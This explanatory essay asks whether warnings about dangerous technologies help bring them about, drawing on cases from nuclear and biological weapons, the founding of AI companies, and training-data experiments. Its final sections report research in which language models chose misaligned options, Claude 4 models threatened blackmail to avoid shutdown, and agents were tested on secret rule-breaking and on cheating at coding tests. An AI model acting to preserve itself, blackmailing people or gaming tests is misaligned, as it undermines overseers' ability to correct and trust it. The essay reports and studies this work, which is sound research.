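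The hydrogen bomb comes closest to showing that a warning can cause what it warns of. Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996), describes how its American advocates overcame opposition from the government's scientific advisers by arguing that the Soviet Union might already be ahead, though they had no information about the Soviet programme. In the summer of 1949, Soviet physicists had recommended going ahead with the weapon, but Beria, preoccupied with the first atomic test, had not acted. On 31 January 1950, President Truman announced that the United States would develop it. Beria immediately asked for draft decrees, and Stalin signed them within a month. In a covering letter, Beria argued that the Soviet Union needed the bomb because its enemy was going to have one.

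This looks much like Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy. Americans believed they were in a race, acted on that belief in public, and so gave the Soviets a reason to compete. But the announcement probably sped up the Soviet work more than it changed its direction. Soviet scientists had been studying designs since 1948, after intelligence about earlier American research aroused their leaders' interest, and Beria might well have returned to their proposal anyway now that the atomic test was done.

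### Biological weapons

Shiro Ishii was the Japanese army doctor behind Unit 731, which killed thousands of people while developing biological weapons. Histories of the unit often repeat a story that Ishii read about the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, and reasoned that governments would not ban something that did not work. If the story is true, the ban encouraged him to pursue weapons whose use it prohibited.

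The story is plausible but not well established. It depends on later testimony about what Ishii was thinking, and he had good reason to tell it, since the great powers' fear of biological weapons was a good argument for funding his work. German agents had already used disease against their enemies' livestock in the First World War, so the idea was not new in 1925. Ishii was also ambitious, his army was worried about the Soviet Union, and Japan's seizure of Manchuria in 1931 gave him a place to work with little scrutiny. The Protocol may have encouraged him, but we can't infer that he would have done something else without it.

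Fear of a rival is a better-supported motive. Britain and the United States built up biological weapons programmes in the Second World War largely because they feared a German one. Hitler had forbidden offensive research, so they had overestimated the German threat, as they did with the atomic bomb.

The evidence for the al-Qaeda case is a memo written in April 1999 by Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the group's leader. It was on a computer that al-Qaeda's leaders had used, which an American reporter bought in Kabul in 2001. Zawahiri wrote that his side had become aware of chemical and biological weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern about how easily people could make them. He was writing privately to a colleague, so he was not trying to embarrass Western officials.

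He may still have exaggerated. A former member testified that al-Qaeda had tried to buy uranium in the early 1990s, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway had made chemical terrorism world news. The group was already looking for ways to kill large numbers of people, and the warnings seem to have drawn its attention to particular ones, much as Bostrom's account of an adversary's search would predict. As far as is publicly known, al-Qaeda recruited people with scientific training and started work in Afghanistan, but had no usable biological weapon when the American invasion disrupted the effort in 2001. The memo is good evidence that a warning can attract somebody's interest, but not that a warning has led to a biological attack.

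### A warning that worked

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere, break apart in sunlight and release chlorine. They said the chlorine would destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet radiation. Nobody had yet observed the damage. Industry disputed the theory, but many American consumers stopped buying CFC sprays, and in 1978 the United States banned most of them.

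Stronger evidence for the warning came in 1985, when British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Two years later governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to cutting CFC production, and they later tightened it into a phase-out. Every member of the United Nations has since joined. In 2022 a UN-sponsored scientific panel projected that, under current policies, ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. Historians disagree about how much credit belongs to the science, diplomacy and the availability of substitutes, but without the warning nobody would have had a reason to look for substitutes.

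The warning about CFCs could hardly have backfired. Companies made CFCs to cool food and propel hairspray, and the loss of ozone was a side effect that no customer wanted, so learning about it gave nobody a new reason to make more. Governments wanted the atomic bomb, however, because of the destruction that Szilard warned about.

### Why counting cases doesn't settle the question

These cases are a biased sample. A builder inspired by a warning may say so in a memo or a memoir, but if people keep quiet about an idea and nobody else thinks of it, historians usually have nothing to find. We know about the carbon measurement because the Americans won the war, talked about their work afterwards and left papers that Weart could read, and because captured reports revealed the Germans' mistake. Other successes like it may have gone unrecorded.

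The record can also miss evidence in favour of warnings. A warning that puts people off an idea can leave as little trace as a secret that is kept. So can the harm done by silence when people fail to prepare for a danger because nobody told them about it. We can't compare the two policies because nobody knows how many dangerous ideas people discussed, how many they kept quiet, and what followed in each group. The anecdotes show that attention can add to a danger, but not how often it does.

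### When attention adds to danger

The cases are more useful for working out when a warning might be dangerous. Suppose a warning is news to 1,000 groups, one in 100 of them would want to act on it, and one in 100 of those could. On average, the warning creates 0.1 new builders. If the means become easier to obtain, so that one in ten of the willing groups could act, it creates one. If the warning is news to nobody, or nobody wants the result, or nobody has the means, it creates none.

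Keeping quiet about a fission bomb would have achieved little, because physicists in several countries saw the possibility within months of fission's discovery. The carbon result was more worth keeping secret, because a competent German team had tried to find the answer and failed. An atomic bomb also took a state and an enormous workforce to build, so a terrorist who read about it in 1940 could have done nothing. Zawahiri's interest was more worrying because he had noticed the claim that the weapons in question were easy to make.

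A warning's effect also depends on what people want from the technology. A warning about losing control of an AI system resembles the ozone warning in that nobody wants the outcome. But people also learn from it that AI may become extremely powerful, and some of them will want that power. A warning about misuse is closer to the al-Qaeda case, especially if it describes a method.

Fear of a rival can lead people to build a weapon that they would prefer nobody had. This fear depends on believing that somebody else is ahead, not on learning a new idea. The Allies misjudged Germany's progress in 1941, and the American advocates of the hydrogen bomb were guessing about Soviet progress in 1950. In both cases, better information about the rival might have slowed the work more than silence about the danger.

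People can also warn of a danger without revealing everything they know about it. In 1940 Szilard was warning officials about the bomb, persuading physicists to withhold results that would help someone build one, and holding back his own paper on how to make a reactor work.

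## Has worry about AI sped up the building of AI?

Szilard took his fears to physicists and governments, who decided whether to build a bomb, but some of the people who took warnings about AI most seriously founded AI companies themselves. Émile Torres, who had defended the worriers against Shermer in 2017, had turned against them by 2024. In Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, Torres argued that nobody had done more than the "doomers" to speed up the race to build AGI, and that without them there would probably be no race now.

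Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tweeted in February 2023 that Yudkowsky "has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (reproduced in Smoking Robot's *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted*, 2023). He said that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when few people took AGI seriously, and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". Torres thinks Altman was partly trolling, and Altman did joke that Yudkowsky might deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for it. But much of the other evidence about how these companies began supports his claim.

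### DeepMind

*How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) describes how Yudkowsky first wanted to hasten "the singularity", the point at which AI starts to redesign itself and quickly outstrips people, and only later came to expect disaster from it. The stated topics of the mailing list he set up in 2001 included "strategies to accelerate the Singularity". Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, wrote for that list.

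In 2006 Yudkowsky, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel started the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference on the promise and dangers of AGI. Legg and Demis Hassabis spoke there in 2010. According to Salon, Hassabis went back to Thiel's house afterwards and asked him to fund DeepMind, and Thiel put in $1.85 million. A year after he helped to found DeepMind, Legg wrote on LessWrong, Yudkowsky's forum, that AGI was his "number 1 risk for this century".

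Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype who had been persuaded of the danger by Yudkowsky's writing, also invested in DeepMind. Critics often name him and Thiel as the people who got it started, but Tallinn wrote in a comment on a forum post called *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* that he had taken no part in the first round of funding, and that his fund had invested later and ended up with about 1% of the company.

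So Altman was right that Yudkowsky's circle helped DeepMind get funded. Torres suggests that without the Summit, DeepMind might not have started when it did, or at all. This is plausible because few investors in 2010 would have funded an attempt at AGI. But Hassabis and Legg already wanted to build it, and the Summit only introduced them to Thiel, a wealthy investor. It is also hard to attribute that introduction to worry about AI, because the conference advertised the benefits of AGI along with the risks, and Hassabis could still have met Thiel there if the organisers had left out the risks.

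### OpenAI

Fear played a larger part in the founding of OpenAI. In early 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. On 25 May he emailed Elon Musk, who had been giving similar warnings. The email became public through a later lawsuit and appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. Altman began by asking whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and answered "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google, which had bought DeepMind the year before, to do it first. He suggested that Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran, should begin a "Manhattan Project for AI". Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

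Altman decided to build AI partly because he thought it was dangerous, but also because he believed that nobody could prevent it and that Google was the wrong company to have it. Chadwick had reasoned in much the same way about the atomic bomb. Altman was also ambitious. In a second email, in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he described the mission as creating the first general AI and using it for "individual empowerment", with safety as a "first-class requirement". We can't tell from this how much he would have wanted to build AI if he had thought it harmless.

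Musk's motive is clearer. When a reporter asked him in April 2016 about Mark Zuckerberg calling his fears "hysterical", he replied that AI was a double-edged sword, that no one company or person should control it, and that this was why he and the others had created OpenAI. He has since given similar explanations. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman frets over 'potentially scary' A.I. tools* (Mollman, 2023) quotes a tweet in which he called OpenAI a "counterweight to Google". Fortune (2026) reported that in court in April 2026 he traced the company to an argument in which Google's co-founder Larry Page accused him of favouring humans over digital life: "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'".

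By then Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its original purpose, so he had an interest in making that purpose sound noble. The trial didn't test his account, because the jury found he had sued too late, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). The 2016 email is better evidence, since he wrote it before the quarrel.

OpenAI was competing with DeepMind from the start. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million, so as not to sound hopeless beside Google and Facebook. On the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone he had hired, and OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000. Two months later Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He thought its chance of building a "deep mind" would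 probably pass 10% within two or three years, and said he had always found it "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". DeepMind didn't build one in that time. That doesn't refute an estimate just above 10%, but Musk was spending as if the danger were close, much as the Allies had with Germany.

The company's good intentions also helped it recruit. Altman told Musk that the new staff were happy to hear DeepMind's offers because DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. They were some of the best researchers in the field, and several had taken large pay cuts to join. But the mission that attracted them was mostly about sharing the benefits of AI, and the opening paragraphs that Musk and Altman drafted for the launch did not mention extinction.

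Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares write in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, an online supplement to their book on the subject, that they spoke to Altman and Musk before OpenAI was founded and told them the idea seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. If that is right, and if Altman's tweet was at least partly serious, Altman accepted Yudkowsky's view of the stakes but ignored his advice.

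Musk now agrees that the plan backfired. In *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), the transcript of a July 2026 interview with *The Economist*, he said that creating OpenAI, and Anthropic's later departure from it, had "knock-on effects that accelerated AI, which wasn't really my intention". Founders rarely admit this, though the account also gives him a major role in AI's development. He had drawn a different lesson from it than Yudkowsky would. He told the interviewer that a person could be sad about the acceleration or "join the club". In 2023 he signed the letter calling for a six-month pause, and four months later he announced his own AI company, xAI.

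### Anthropic

In 2013, before he had a job in the technology industry, Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was discussing the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) links to a 62-page record of a debate about this risk between Amodei, Yudkowsky and others. At OpenAI in 2017, Amodei talked publicly about his fear of an "arms race" in which companies would neglect safety, and hired an adviser, Page Hedley, to work on preventing one. Hedley proposed a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body. He recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

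Over the next three years Amodei did as much as anyone to speed OpenAI up. Karen Hao, a journalist who had long reported on the company, tells the story in her 2025 book *Empire of AI*. Amodei and Alec Radford led the work on GPT-2, which was among the largest language models of its time, with 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). In April 2019 researchers showed an enlarged version to Bill Gates, the last important doubter at Microsoft, which won him over just enough for Microsoft to invest. Microsoft then supplied a computer with 10,000 of the best chips available. Amodei wanted to use all of them at once on GPT-3, when people called a model large if it needed a few dozen.

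Many of Amodei's colleagues doubted that scaling up would work, and some wanted to go more gradually. Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible but hold back the release, so that it would have time to make the model safe before less careful competitors caught up. Yudkowsky and Soares write that, before Amodei joined OpenAI, they had advised him against pushing for larger models. He won the argument partly for reasons other than safety. According to Hao, Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, wanted to test a theory about scaling, Brockman wanted to raise the company's profile, and Altman wanted to make the most ambitious attempt he could.

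In 2021 Amodei and six colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic. According to The News International, Musk says they had lost trust in Altman's leadership. Tallinn led an early funding round of $124 million. The split turned one frontier developer with a worried faction into two, each raising money to outdo the other. It is less clear how much this sped up AI development, since many of the same people would have been building models at OpenAI anyway. By July 2026 Musk considered Anthropic the leader in AI.

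### Safety research that improved the product

Amodei's interest in language models grew partly out of a safety project on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which means training a model on people's ratings of what it does. Amodei, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early demonstration in 2017, using video games and simulated robots.

The method was meant for goals that are hard to specify. Hardly anyone could write a formula for a good backflip, for example, but most people can watch two clips of a robot and pick the one that looks more like a backflip. The researchers collected choices like these and used them to train a second model, the reward model, which gives every clip a score. They then trained the robot by trial and error to do whatever earned a high score. The reward model has to find scores that fit the choices people made, and the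 usual assumption is that

P(people prefer A to B) = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B)).

If clips A and B have the same score, the formula gives a 50% chance that a person will choose A. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the chance is about 73%. If people choose clips like A more often than that, training pushes the scores further apart. The reward model can score clips that nobody has watched, so people had to rate less than 1% of what the system did.

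The same method works on written answers. A language model that has only been pretrained continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Developers usually train it to imitate good answers first and then apply the feedback. OpenAI did this to GPT-3 and reported in 2022 that its raters preferred the answers of a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original with 175 billion. ChatGPT, released that November, was trained in nearly the same way.

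According to Hao, ChatGPT set off the boom. After GPT-3, Google's head of research urged his division to pool its computing power for one giant model, but Google's leaders did not take this up until ChatGPT frightened them into declaring a "code red". Chinese companies and investors also began to fund enormous models only after they saw ChatGPT. If ChatGPT could not have succeeded without RLHF, then this piece of safety research helped start the boom.

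Christiano answered this charge in a January 2023 post, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He estimated that the effect on the pace of AI had been small. He argued that RLHF was not yet very important to companies' profits, because imitating good answers worked nearly as well, and that as it became more important, somebody else would have been more certain to develop it. He also thought much of any delay would have been temporary, because people would have underestimated what the models could do and then invested faster when they found out. He weighed the effect on pace against the benefit for safety, since researchers needed a basic method that worked before they could study the harder problems.

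Christiano was defending his own work, and he wrote only two months after ChatGPT appeared, when nobody knew how large the boom would be. His point about imitation is still good. It suggests that safety-minded people did more to speed up AI by making GPT-2 and GPT-3 so large than by inventing RLHF. Making the models that large also had a safety motive, because feedback on backflips could not teach a machine much about ethics. Amodei told Hao in 2019 that he wanted a model good enough "that we can really have a meaningful conversation about human values".

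### "A Climb to Armageddon"

*AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, a philosophy paper by Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, argues that safety measures may be dangerous even when they work. The paper's example is a climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. Giving it to her would be wrong, because she would climb higher before falling and die instead of breaking a few bones.

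Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

1. A safety failure is certain to happen at some point.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to go.
3. We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we take safety measures than if we don't.
4. If we expect an action to make things go worse, we shouldn't take it.

The argument's conclusion is that we should not take safety measures. The argument doesn't apply to safety measures in general. Sterilising a scalpel, for example, doesn't help to make scalpels more dangerous. The three philosophers offer the argument as a puzzle for anyone who dislikes its conclusion, not as a recommendation to be careless. They mention bans on some kinds of AI research as one policy that might follow from it.

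Some invented numbers make the replies easier to compare. Suppose the harm from a failure is the square of the AI's power, and the first failure comes when power is 4 without safety measures, or 10 with them. The first failure then does 16 units of harm without the measures and 100 with them.

Optimists reject the first premise. If the safety measures had a more than 84% chance of preventing failure for good, the expected harm would fall below 16 and the measures would be worth having. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that anyone can make AI that reliable. Every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people or equipment. Safety also requires precision, whereas a powerful system can do damage by acting almost at random. And if AI helps to provide the protection, the balance between protection and danger will fluctuate, and one bad period could be enough for a failure. These are good reasons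 to expect failures, but they don't show that a failure is certain. The three philosophers also mention the reply that people might choose not to build very powerful AI at all, but they leave it for later work. Pinker was counting on that outcome.

Others reject the second premise because they think we can limit the damage when a failure comes. Cappelen and colleagues answer that the same human weaknesses limit these measures too, and that some of the measures will also delay the failure. But they concede that it could be a great idea to fix handles to the cliff, which would make the climb easier and also give the climber something to grab as she fell. Much practical safety work is like these handles. For example, a monitor that catches an AI agent misbehaving and shuts it down prevents some failures and cuts others short.

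The most damaging reply, I think the paper's own examples suggest, concerns what happens after the first failure.

An AI industry that has an accident keeps its chips, methods and staff, whereas a climber who falls has to start again from the ground. If the industry carries on from where it was and fails again when power reaches 10, going without safety measures causes 116 units of harm instead of 100. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a terrorist plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city, and we can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack larger, but of course we should save it.

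They reply that the loss of the village might lead people to protect the town. That could happen, and Shah expects people to learn from small AI failures in this way. But when defenders of safety say that people will learn from failures, Cappelen and colleagues answer that human institutions learn too slowly to keep up with AI. If so, there is little to gain by allowing an early accident.

The third premise is true of some safety work. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that AI that seems safe will attract more funding and so advance faster, and RLHF fits that pattern. The premise is much less true of a test that leads a company to withhold a model. The argument is therefore a reason to ask whether each safety measure speeds up the builders, but it gives worried people little reason to give up safety work altogether.

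### Is talk of extinction a form of marketing?

Some critics accept that talk of danger has helped the AI companies and conclude that this is why the companies talk about it. Alexander distinguishes several versions of the charge. One is that the warnings are hype, since an AI clever enough to kill everybody must also be clever enough to handle a business's paperwork. Another is that the warnings distract the public from present harms such as plagiarism. The most popular is that the big companies want rules only they can meet, so that governments will shut out their smaller rivals.

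Alexander, a blogger who has written about AI risk for many years, calls all of these clearly false. He points out that experts outside the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented work at major AI conferences, most of them academics, over half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power at 10% or more, though worried researchers may have been more likely to respond. He also lists people who gave up money to speak out, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, though this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Finally, he shows that Amodei had the same fears years before he had anything to sell.

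Katja Grace, who led that survey, makes the historical case in *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies*. In 2009, a year before DeepMind was founded, she went to stay with people who worried about AI, and there seemed to be about twenty of them in the area. In 2014 she was studying Szilard's attempts at secrecy to learn whether it was useful to work on a risk that most of her colleagues thought was at least a decade away. When she first surveyed AI researchers, in 2016, the median answer was already a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction.

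This settles where the idea came from, but a reader replied to Grace that nobody could say so quickly whether companies were *using* it. Another commented that a warning can be both sincere and convenient. The second reader argued that if talk of danger only hurt the industry, we would expect most of its leaders to dismiss it.

Many leaders of AI companies play down the danger. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was not at all worried about AGI arriving, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which has profited from the boom more than almost anyone, compared AI to a microwave oven. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that when Altman addressed Congress that year, he listed concerns such as privacy and disinformation but left out the threat to human existence that he had described in 2015. A company that thought extinction was its best sales pitch would be unlikely to leave it out when addressing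 Congress. The warnings have since become louder again, and Alexander notes that some companies were calling for a coordinated slowdown in 2026, which they would be unlikely to want if their only aim were to sell more AI.

The warnings may still have had a commercial effect. Altman's first recruits seem to have been sincere, and their sincerity helped make OpenAI attractive to work for. An investor who hears an honest warning that AI could overpower humanity also learns that the technology might be worth a great deal of money. Nobody has measured how much investment resulted from such warnings. As Yudkowsky and Soares say, whether discussing a danger is profitable has no bearing on whether the danger is real.

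### Who, when and whether

Torres and Altman combine claims that need different evidence. The easiest claim to establish is that worry influenced *who* built AI. Musk wrote in 2016 that he helped create OpenAI because he feared what one company might do with AI, and Amodei was worried about superintelligence long before he founded Anthropic. The evidence is weaker for DeepMind, since its founders met their first big investor through a circle of people who were at least as excited as they were afraid.

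Worry also probably made powerful AI come sooner, though nobody knows by how much. The best evidence is Hao's finding that, even in Silicon Valley, no other company or investor put comparable sums into scaling language models until ChatGPT had shown that it was worthwhile. Without OpenAI, that demonstration would probably have come later. But worry was only part of the reason for what OpenAI did. Hao attributes it to the company's billionaire backers, its unusual ideology and Altman's talent for raising money. The technical foundation, a design called the transformer, came from Google, which also had the computing power and the researchers to build on it. Without OpenAI, the delay might have been months or several years.

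Even if warnings sped up the building of AI a great deal in the past, that would not show that people should stop giving them now. In the previous section's example, a warning led people to start building AI only if it was news to them. Altman said Yudkowsky's help mattered when AGI was far outside respectable opinion. By 2026 the companies were advertising the power of AI themselves, so investors did not need a warning to notice it.

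There is very little evidence that powerful AI would *never* have been built without worry about it. Torres does not quite claim this, since a race that would not be happening "right now" might still have started later. Altman asserts the opposite in his email, but he was proposing to build powerful AI and so had a motive to think it inevitable. Stronger evidence is that Hassabis and Legg wanted to build AGI before they met Thiel, and that Google and Meta had commercial reasons to improve AI whether or not anyone feared it.

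## Does writing about dangerous AI make AI systems behave dangerously?

Szilard's warnings about the bomb could do harm only by influencing people, but warnings about AI, such as Yudkowsky's, might also influence AI systems directly. Language models learn from text, which includes decades of stories, essays and research papers about machines that deceive people, resist being switched off or take over the world. A model might learn from these that AI behaves badly, and then behave badly itself. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where "misaligned" means behaving in ways the developers did not intend. As in Merton's bank run, the prediction would help cause what it predicts.

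### How a story could shape a model

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text, mostly from the internet. Midtraining continues this on a smaller amount of better or more specialised text. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, through methods including human feedback and trial-and-error practice on tasks such as coding.

To predict a story well, a language model needs some idea of what each character would do next. Anthropic therefore compares language models to actors or authors who can simulate many characters, including the assistant that users talk to. The worry is that the assistant will behave like the AI characters in the training text. Anthropic's *Persona selection model* cites HAL 9000 and the Terminator as examples of the "baggage" that comes with being an AI.

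Models can learn a behavior from text that describes it. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* mentions an experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". When they told the model that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German. Something similar happened by accident while Anthropic was training Claude 4. The model sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from one of the company's safety papers, probably because its training text included transcripts that Anthropic had published. The company had to take extra steps to stop this.

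Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, set out the general hypothesis in March 2025 in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*. He wanted researchers to test it and developers to act quickly if the tests confirmed it. He later told Transformer that the effect was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thought the mechanism was probably real. He was suspicious because the misbehaviour of real models closely matched what people had predicted online. But the predictions may simply have been right, or researchers may be finding only what they look for. To tell whether the writing itself had an effect, researchers had to train models that differed only in the text about AI in their training data.

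### Four models with different reading

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) each, then midtrained them on about 50 billion more. They trained the first model on ordinary text. For the second, they used a list of key terms to filter out documents about AI, along with hostile portrayals of other non-human minds. This removed about 9% of the pretraining text, which they replaced with more of the remaining text.

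The other two models got the ordinary text plus AI-written news articles, research papers, film summaries and other documents, which made up about 1% of the total. In these documents, an AI faced a tempting choice, and it did the wrong thing in one model's set and the right thing in the other's.

The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with two options. In one scenario, an AI is designing its successor and can either make it share the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The misaligned option would always help an AI pursue a wide range of possible goals, for example by keeping it switched on. The 2,671 main scenarios came from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the researchers based the added documents on them. They took the other 1,503 from a textbook and wrote no documents about them, to see whether any effect would carry over to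 new situations.

The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option, before and after identical post-training. In both cases the researchers told the model it was an AI.

| Training text | Main questions, before | Held-out questions, before | Main questions, after | Held-out questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 41% | 39% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% | 31% | 26% |
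| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Stories of aligned AI added | 9% | 6% | 12% | 10% |

Filtering out the discussion of AI reduced misaligned choices by 14 percentage points on the main questions and 18 on the others. This is good evidence that what people write about AI affects how a model behaves. It is weaker evidence that warnings do harm, because the filter also removed product news, technical writing and robot stories that nobody meant as a warning. We can't tell how much of the difference came from each kind of text.

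The added stories of misaligned AI are a more direct test. They raised the rate by six points on the scenarios they described and had no effect on the held-out questions. The stories of aligned AI reduced the rate by more than 30 points on both sets. The effects may differ because the web already contains many stories about bad AI, so another 1% added little, while detailed accounts of an AI making a difficult choice well were rare.

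Tice and colleagues suggest a related reason why good examples worked better than filtering. The example documents often showed an AI considering the harmful option and rejecting it. The filtered model had read almost nothing about AI in such situations, so it had no good example to follow. Using both methods lowered the rate on the main questions to 4% before post-training, but afterwards it was 11%, hardly better than the 12% from good examples alone.

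The type of good example also mattered. Adding classic novels rewritten to include a kindly AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a happy and steadfast AI companion, worked much less well than adding documents about AI facing high-stakes decisions. Much of a novel is plot and scenery, and Huck's companion rarely faces decisions of that kind.

### The model that read the worst stories

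After post-training, the model trained on extra stories about misaligned AI chose the misaligned option on 27% of the main questions, compared with 41% for the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues had not expected this result. They tentatively suggest that training on many examples of bad behaviour early on may have made that behaviour easier to find and correct in post-training.

The timing of the stories made a large difference. When the researchers added them only during midtraining, the rate on the main questions rose to 67%. Post-training then lowered it to 47%, still higher than the ordinary model's rate. So negative stories can do lasting harm if they are added late in training. Most public warnings are scattered through the pretraining text, so their effect should be closer to the version of the experiment in which the harm did not last.

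The models were small by 2026 standards, and the researchers could do only one training run for each kind of text, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Choosing between two written options is also much easier than behaving well through a long task. Most of the safety examples in post-training were about refusing harmful requests and had little to do with deception or seeking power, which may be why post-training changed the ordinary model so little.

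The researchers also tested publicly available models of about the same size. OLMo-3 7B, which its developers had trained without any of these stories, chose the misaligned option on 14% of the main questions, almost as low as the 12% for the model given good examples. Other differences in training can evidently matter as much as the stories.

### A larger model and more realistic tests

In March 2026, Tomek Korbak and eight colleagues tried the method on a more capable model, similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, and reported the results in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*. They trained one copy of a pretrained model on 230,000 of Tice's documents about aligned AI, a second on the same number about misaligned AI, and a third on neither set. They then gave all three reasoning training on mathematics, coding and similar problems. They left out safety training so that it would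 not hide the effect of the documents.

On Tice's two-option questions, the three versions came out in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller. The researchers then ran seven chat tests on matters such as deceiving users and removing safety checks. On five of them, the version trained on text about aligned AI and the version trained on text about misaligned AI did about equally well. The aligned-AI version did better on a blackmail test, but the misaligned-AI version did better on a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing.

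In the last set of tests, the models acted as agents. Some tests gave them a chance to break rules secretly, and others gave them coding problems they could pass only by cheating. On average, the three versions did not differ significantly.

The effect was clearest on questions that closely resembled the documents, and it mostly disappeared in more realistic situations. On the chat tests, the versions trained on text about misaligned AI or aligned AI did at least as well as the version trained on neither. OpenAI's researchers suggest that reading about alignment failures of any kind may make it easier for a model to learn good behaviour later. If so, warnings might even help. But the researchers called their results preliminary, and 340 million tokens of stories may have been too few to have a lasting effect. The models may also have learned to recognise tests.

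### Why Claude resorted to blackmail

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI in blaming fiction. In one of its tests, an AI agent reading a company's email learns that the employee who is about to shut it down is having an affair. Claude 4 models sometimes threatened to reveal the affair. In May 2026 the company posted on X that it believed the behaviour originally came from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to *Anthropic Says Claude Turned Evil for a Bizarre Reason* (Vermes, 2026).

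In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first considered whether post-training had accidentally rewarded dangerous behaviour, and decided that it probably had not. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, so it did not cover an agent working on its own with access to email, and this gap seemed to be the problem. They think that in this unfamiliar situation the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI in such a story to do.

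Two findings support this. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if it were no longer playing the character it had learned in safety training. The researchers also trained a model on stories about admirable AI and documents about Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through further trial-and-error training.

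*Anthropic's focus on hyperstition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this does not show that stories about evil AI caused the behavior. ("Hyperstition" means fiction that makes itself real.) The model could have learned about blackmail from stories about people, such as an employee about to lose his job. It could also have picked up a weak drive for power during post-training. In either case, many good stories might have hidden the problem.

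The critic is right that fixing the behavior does not show what caused it. Kutasov's results make it likely that something in pretraining was responsible, but not that it was text about AI. A better test would be to remove the stories about evil AI from the pretraining data, retrain the same model, and see whether it still resorted to blackmail. Tice's filtered model is the closest anyone has come to this, but it was far too small to work as an agent. Outsiders also can't easily check Anthropic's results. Tice's laboratory complained in *Announcing Geodesic Research* that the company had not described its methods in enough detail for others to repeat them.

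The most efficient remedy in Anthropic's experiments was training the model on examples of ethical advice, not on fiction. Kutasov and colleagues first trained the model on examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in situations much like those in the tests. Across three tests, including blackmail, this reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also gave thoughtful ethical reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3%. The researchers did at least as well with a small set of conversations in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave careful advice.

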